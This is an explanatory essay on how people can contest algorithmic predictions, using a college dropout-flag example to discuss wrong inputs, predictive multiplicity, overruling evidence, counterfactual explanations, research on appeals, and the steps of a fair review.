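3. Retrieve the saved record, reproduce the score and check the facts behind it. If a fact is wrong, correct it and run the model again before explaining anything.
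4. List every feature the model used for this person, in words that the person can understand. The GDPR asks for particular care when the reader is a child.
5. Give the score, the threshold and a few changes that would have altered the result, after testing each one on the model. If the answer includes attributions, name the reference.
6. Say who made the decision, how much they relied on the score, and why the institution considers these facts relevant.
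7. If a vendor objects that something is secret, explain the rest. In the EU, give the disputed part to the data protection authority or the court.
8. Tell the person how to challenge the decision and who will review it.

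## Contesting a prediction

A person who has received an explanation may still think the prediction is wrong and want someone to reverse it, which is called contestation. A person seeking recourse accepts the present decision and aims for a better one next time. The statement "If you had logged in, we would not have flagged you" can serve either purpose. A student who hadn't logged in can use it as advice for next week, while one who had can use it as evidence that the college's records are wrong.

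Contesting a flag makes most sense when it costs the student something, so suppose that the college bars flagged students from work placements.

### What makes a flag wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, hold institutions to their own standards. The college wants to flag students who are going to leave. Because it can't know who they are, it accepts some mistakes and flags anyone whose risk is at least 50%. The example student could therefore object on two grounds:

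- The student is not in fact going to leave.
- Fewer than half of the students whose true features match this student's go on to leave, so the risk is below the college's own threshold.

The stronger objection would be to show that the student will stay, but nobody can observe in October whether a student will leave in May. A student accused of cheating is in a better position, because the accusation is about a past event and there may be evidence of whether it happened.

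### Why a surprising explanation isn't enough

Many writers expect explanations to help people contest predictions by exposing behaviour that conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues, for example, trained a decision tree on German credit records. The tree rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make someone a better risk, so the applicant would have good reason to complain.

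However, the complaint doesn't establish that the rejection was wrong. One of the paper's theorems concerns two people so similar that they ought to get the same decision. If the model approves one and rejects the other, it must be wrong about one of them, but the theorem doesn't show which, so the mistake could be the approval.

The paper's counterexample is an imaginary lender whose applicants differ in a single number between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve people with a chance of at least 0.5. Its model is faulty and doubles the number for anyone below 0.5. These two applicants are close together:

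| Applicant | True chance of repaying | Correct decision | Model's estimate | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person complaining | 0.20 | reject | 0.40 | reject |
| A similar person | 0.26 | reject | 0.52 | approve |

If a lender's model rejects one applicant and mistakenly approves a similar one, the rejected applicant can rightly say that the model treats similar people differently. But a lender that corrected the mistake would reject both applicants.

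The college could give the example student much the same answer. Suppose the student points to a classmate who differs only in having logged in, and who is not flagged, with a score of 45. A teacher might agree that one login shouldn't matter so much. The college could accept the whole argument and respond by flagging the classmate too.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove related results for anchors and LIME. If LIME's fit is good enough, a slope that points the wrong way shows only that some of the model's nearby estimates are inaccurate, but every nearby decision could still be right. All these results also assume that the common-sense rule is correct, and it may not be. For example, a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old applicant differently from an 18-year-old, even if they are otherwise alike.

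The theorems are convincing, but they concern only whether to reverse one decision. The German tree correctly classified 68% of its test applicants, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. The researchers had deliberately let the tree fit its training data too closely. A lender that noticed the odd effect of asking for more money would have had good reason to examine the whole model, even without knowing whether that applicant would repay.

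### Wrong inputs

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is a wrong input. Suppose the example student did log in that week, through a phone app whose activity the college doesn't record. With the login entry corrected, the score is:

10 + 20 + 5 + 10 = 45

This is below the threshold of 50, so the flag no longer applies. The proof assumes that the model makes the right decision when its inputs are right. That is a strong assumption, but the college can hardly reject it without casting doubt on the model it used to flag the student. The student still has to show that the login happened, perhaps with the app's log.

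Correcting a wrong part-time entry, by contrast, would not remove the flag. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend "what-if" access, which lets people submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the predictions. The example student needs only one query. A vendor might reasonably object to unlimited access, because eight queries would reveal the entire toy model.

The missing app records may also have affected the model. If students were already using the app when the college collected its training data, the college recorded some students as absent when they had logged in. The corrected score of 45 is then accurate only if app users leave about as often as students who log in through the website. This problem is a reason to retrain the model, but it doesn't justify keeping a flag that depends on a false entry.

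### Predictive multiplicity

Now suppose all three entries are correct. The college trains 20 more models on the same data with the same procedure, varying choices such as the random seed. All 20 meet the same standard of accuracy, but 13 flag the student and 7 don't. This is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models give the same person different predictions.

If the student should be flagged, 7 of the 20 models are wrong. If not, 13 are wrong. At least 7 are therefore wrong in either case, which gives an estimated lower bound on the chance of error:

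min(13/20, 7/20) = 0.35

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The student's recorded features are correct.
- The college's own model is effectively a random draw from the same procedure, and the college has no good reason to think it better than the others.
- The 20 models are independent random draws, and nobody chose them with this student's features in mind.

Twenty models also give only a rough estimate. In a much larger collection, the share of models that don't flag the student could plausibly be from about 18% to 57%.

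The figure of 0.35 is the lowest possible error rate, for this student, of the college's way of producing models, not the probability that this particular flag is wrong. Most of the models agree with the flag, which might count slightly in its favour. The split is therefore a strong reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker one for reversing the flag automatically. If flags led to tutoring instead of a ban, an unflagged student with the same split could argue just as well for being flagged.

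A score of 80 is far above the threshold, so a split like this would mean that the models' scores for the student vary widely. That could happen if the training data contained only a dozen similar students. If all 20 models agreed, the bound would fall to zero, but the flag could still be wrong, because they could all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

### Overruling evidence

Sometimes the inputs are correct and the model has used them well, but it lacks an important fact. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a student accused of cheating who produces drafts, handwritten notes or a version history showing that she wrote the text herself. They call this overruling evidence, meaning facts outside the model's features that would change the decision. A hospital letter covering the week without a login could be overruling evidence for the example student.

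The theoretical support comes from the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. The paper proves that if predictions are the best possible both with and without the extra facts, using those facts can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions.

A college can't apply this proof directly. It has no model that calculates how far a set of drafts lowers the probability of cheating, so a person has to judge, and the student has to explain why the drafts matter. Students will tend to submit whatever helps them, so a reviewer should ask for the full version history instead of a few selected pages. Some honest students keep no drafts, and the reviewer shouldn't treat a lack of drafts as a sign of guilt.

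### Do people still need an explanation?

D-ITP's *AI in court* (2026) makes the usual argument for explanations, that people can't detect errors in a system they don't understand, and so can't contest them. In the example student's case, whether an explanation exposes the error depends on which counterfactual the software returns. A counterfactual about logging in would lead straight to the false entry. But the software might instead return "have no missing assignments", which would also remove the flag but reveal nothing about the login.

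In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe an invented mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank rejects because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it happened to mention that ratio, so Huang and Grote think it better for the bank to check the whole record with her.

If a model has three features, a student doesn't need an explanation to know which input to check. With 130 features, few people would check every entry carefully or know which errors could matter. Attributions can suggest where to start, and a what-if query can then test whether a correction changes the decision. But checking only the few features with the largest attributions would be risky, because a feature with a small attribution can still change the decision in a borderline case.

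Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision. This distinction removes much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers. The theorems show that a clash with common sense can't justify overturning a decision. For a review, Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error, and the German loan applicant had it.

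Explanations are harder to replace when a person objects to the reason for a decision rather than the facts. According to Huang and Grote, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", and the ability to contest decisions is central to it. One of her cases is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled service jobs because of personality tests. To argue that this was discrimination, he needed to know that better test results would have got him an interview. Correcting his record wouldn't have helped if the record was accurate, and equally good models might all have rejected him.

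Behm's case shows that an explanation can be necessary but not sufficient for contesting a prediction. He needed the counterfactual, but he also had to show that his illness explained the results and was irrelevant to the work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support this. The case doesn't contradict the theorems of Freiesleben and colleagues, because they deliberately leave ethical objections of this kind out of their analysis.

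An explanation can also suggest what outside evidence to bring. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. However, thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so even if his objection to the model's reasoning is good, the prediction might be right for a different reason.

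Another difficulty is that the institution usually chooses which explanation to give. An employer could tell a rejected applicant about a missing qualification without disclosing that being of a different race would also have changed the result. Providing every relevant counterfactual soon becomes a lot of work, since even ten yes/no features that the employer must not use would give 1,023 combinations to check.

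Huang and Grote's solution is to let people choose their own queries, up to a limit that protects other people's privacy. They also adopt Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers, who would know the model and the field well enough to help people choose. This is close to what-if access, so a paper that criticises explanations and one that defends them recommend much the same thing.

Queries also can't supply the kind of justification that Górski wants from lenders. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that a justification also helps people choose a suitable way to contest the outcome. A student who disputes a login record needs someone to correct it, but one who thinks the rule is unfair needs to reach whoever set it.

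### Explanations that discourage appeals

Explanations can also make people less inclined to contest a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that an AI-assisted court had ruled against them. Some participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, others received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

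| Average response | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to participants' sense that the court respected them.

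The press release doesn't name the paper, but it is probably *Explanation matters*, which Trinity College Dublin's Professor Brian Barry lists as a 2025 workshop paper on explanations, trust and procedural justice in AI-assisted judging. A FindAPhD advertisement also names Barry and Marius Claudy, the researcher quoted in the release, as joint supervisors of a project on legal AI and public trust.

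These results are encouraging for courts that want people to accept their rulings, but it is unclear whether they are good for accountability. An explanation may save the loser a pointless appeal when the ruling is right, but it may also keep them from getting a wrong ruling corrected. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rulings are wrong, and 60% of losers appeal whether their ruling is right or wrong. The appeal court then reviews 60 of the wrong rulings. If explanations lower the appeal rate to 45% for everyone, it reviews only 45.

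The reported figures don't separate correct rulings from wrong ones, so they can't show whether explanations discourage mainly the hopeless appeals. A better test would deliberately make some of the rulings wrong and check whether participants who received explanations still appealed those. There is some reason to worry that they might not. In one of two experiments in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, a combined form of explanation raised people's trust without making that trust more appropriate.

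People may also behave differently in a real case. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose own cases went through them. Until there is such evidence, a court or college shouldn't treat a fall in appeals as proof that its explanations work. It could instead count the errors in a random sample of uncontested decisions.

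A hearing may show respect better than an explanation does. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people saw AI judges as less fair than human ones, but that both a hearing and more interpretable decisions narrowed the gap. Unlike an explanation, a hearing also lets the person point out a mistake.

### Steps of a fair review

The college could handle the example student's challenge as follows:

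1. The student says what seems wrong. A serious possibility of error is enough to start a review, and the college lifts the placement ban until the review ends.
2. The college appoints a reviewer who took no part in the original decision and has the power to reverse it. The student can get help from an adviser who understands the model and doesn't answer to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer reads the student's file and evidence, and writes down a first opinion before seeing the score.
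4. The reviewer and the student then see the same material: the saved inputs and what each one means, the raw records behind them, the score, the threshold, the explanation, and how often similar flags are wrong. Both can ask for what-if queries.
5. The reviewer corrects any false entries and reruns the version of the model that produced the flag. If the login was real, the score falls to 45, and the reviewer removes the flag and ends the ban.
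6. If the flag survives, someone with no stake in the result retrains the model several times and reports how many versions flag the student. If they are substantially divided, the reviewer gives the score little weight.
7. The reviewer considers evidence that the model didn't use. The reviewer may remove the flag, keep it but end the ban, or confirm both, and gives written reasons that answer the student's objections.
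8. If the student objects to the threshold or to the use of a feature, the reviewer sends the objection to the people responsible for the model, who must reply. The reviewer can still make an exception for this student in the meantime.
9. The college looks for other people affected by the same error. In this case, it corrects the records of everyone who used the app that week and reruns their scores, including those of students who never complained.
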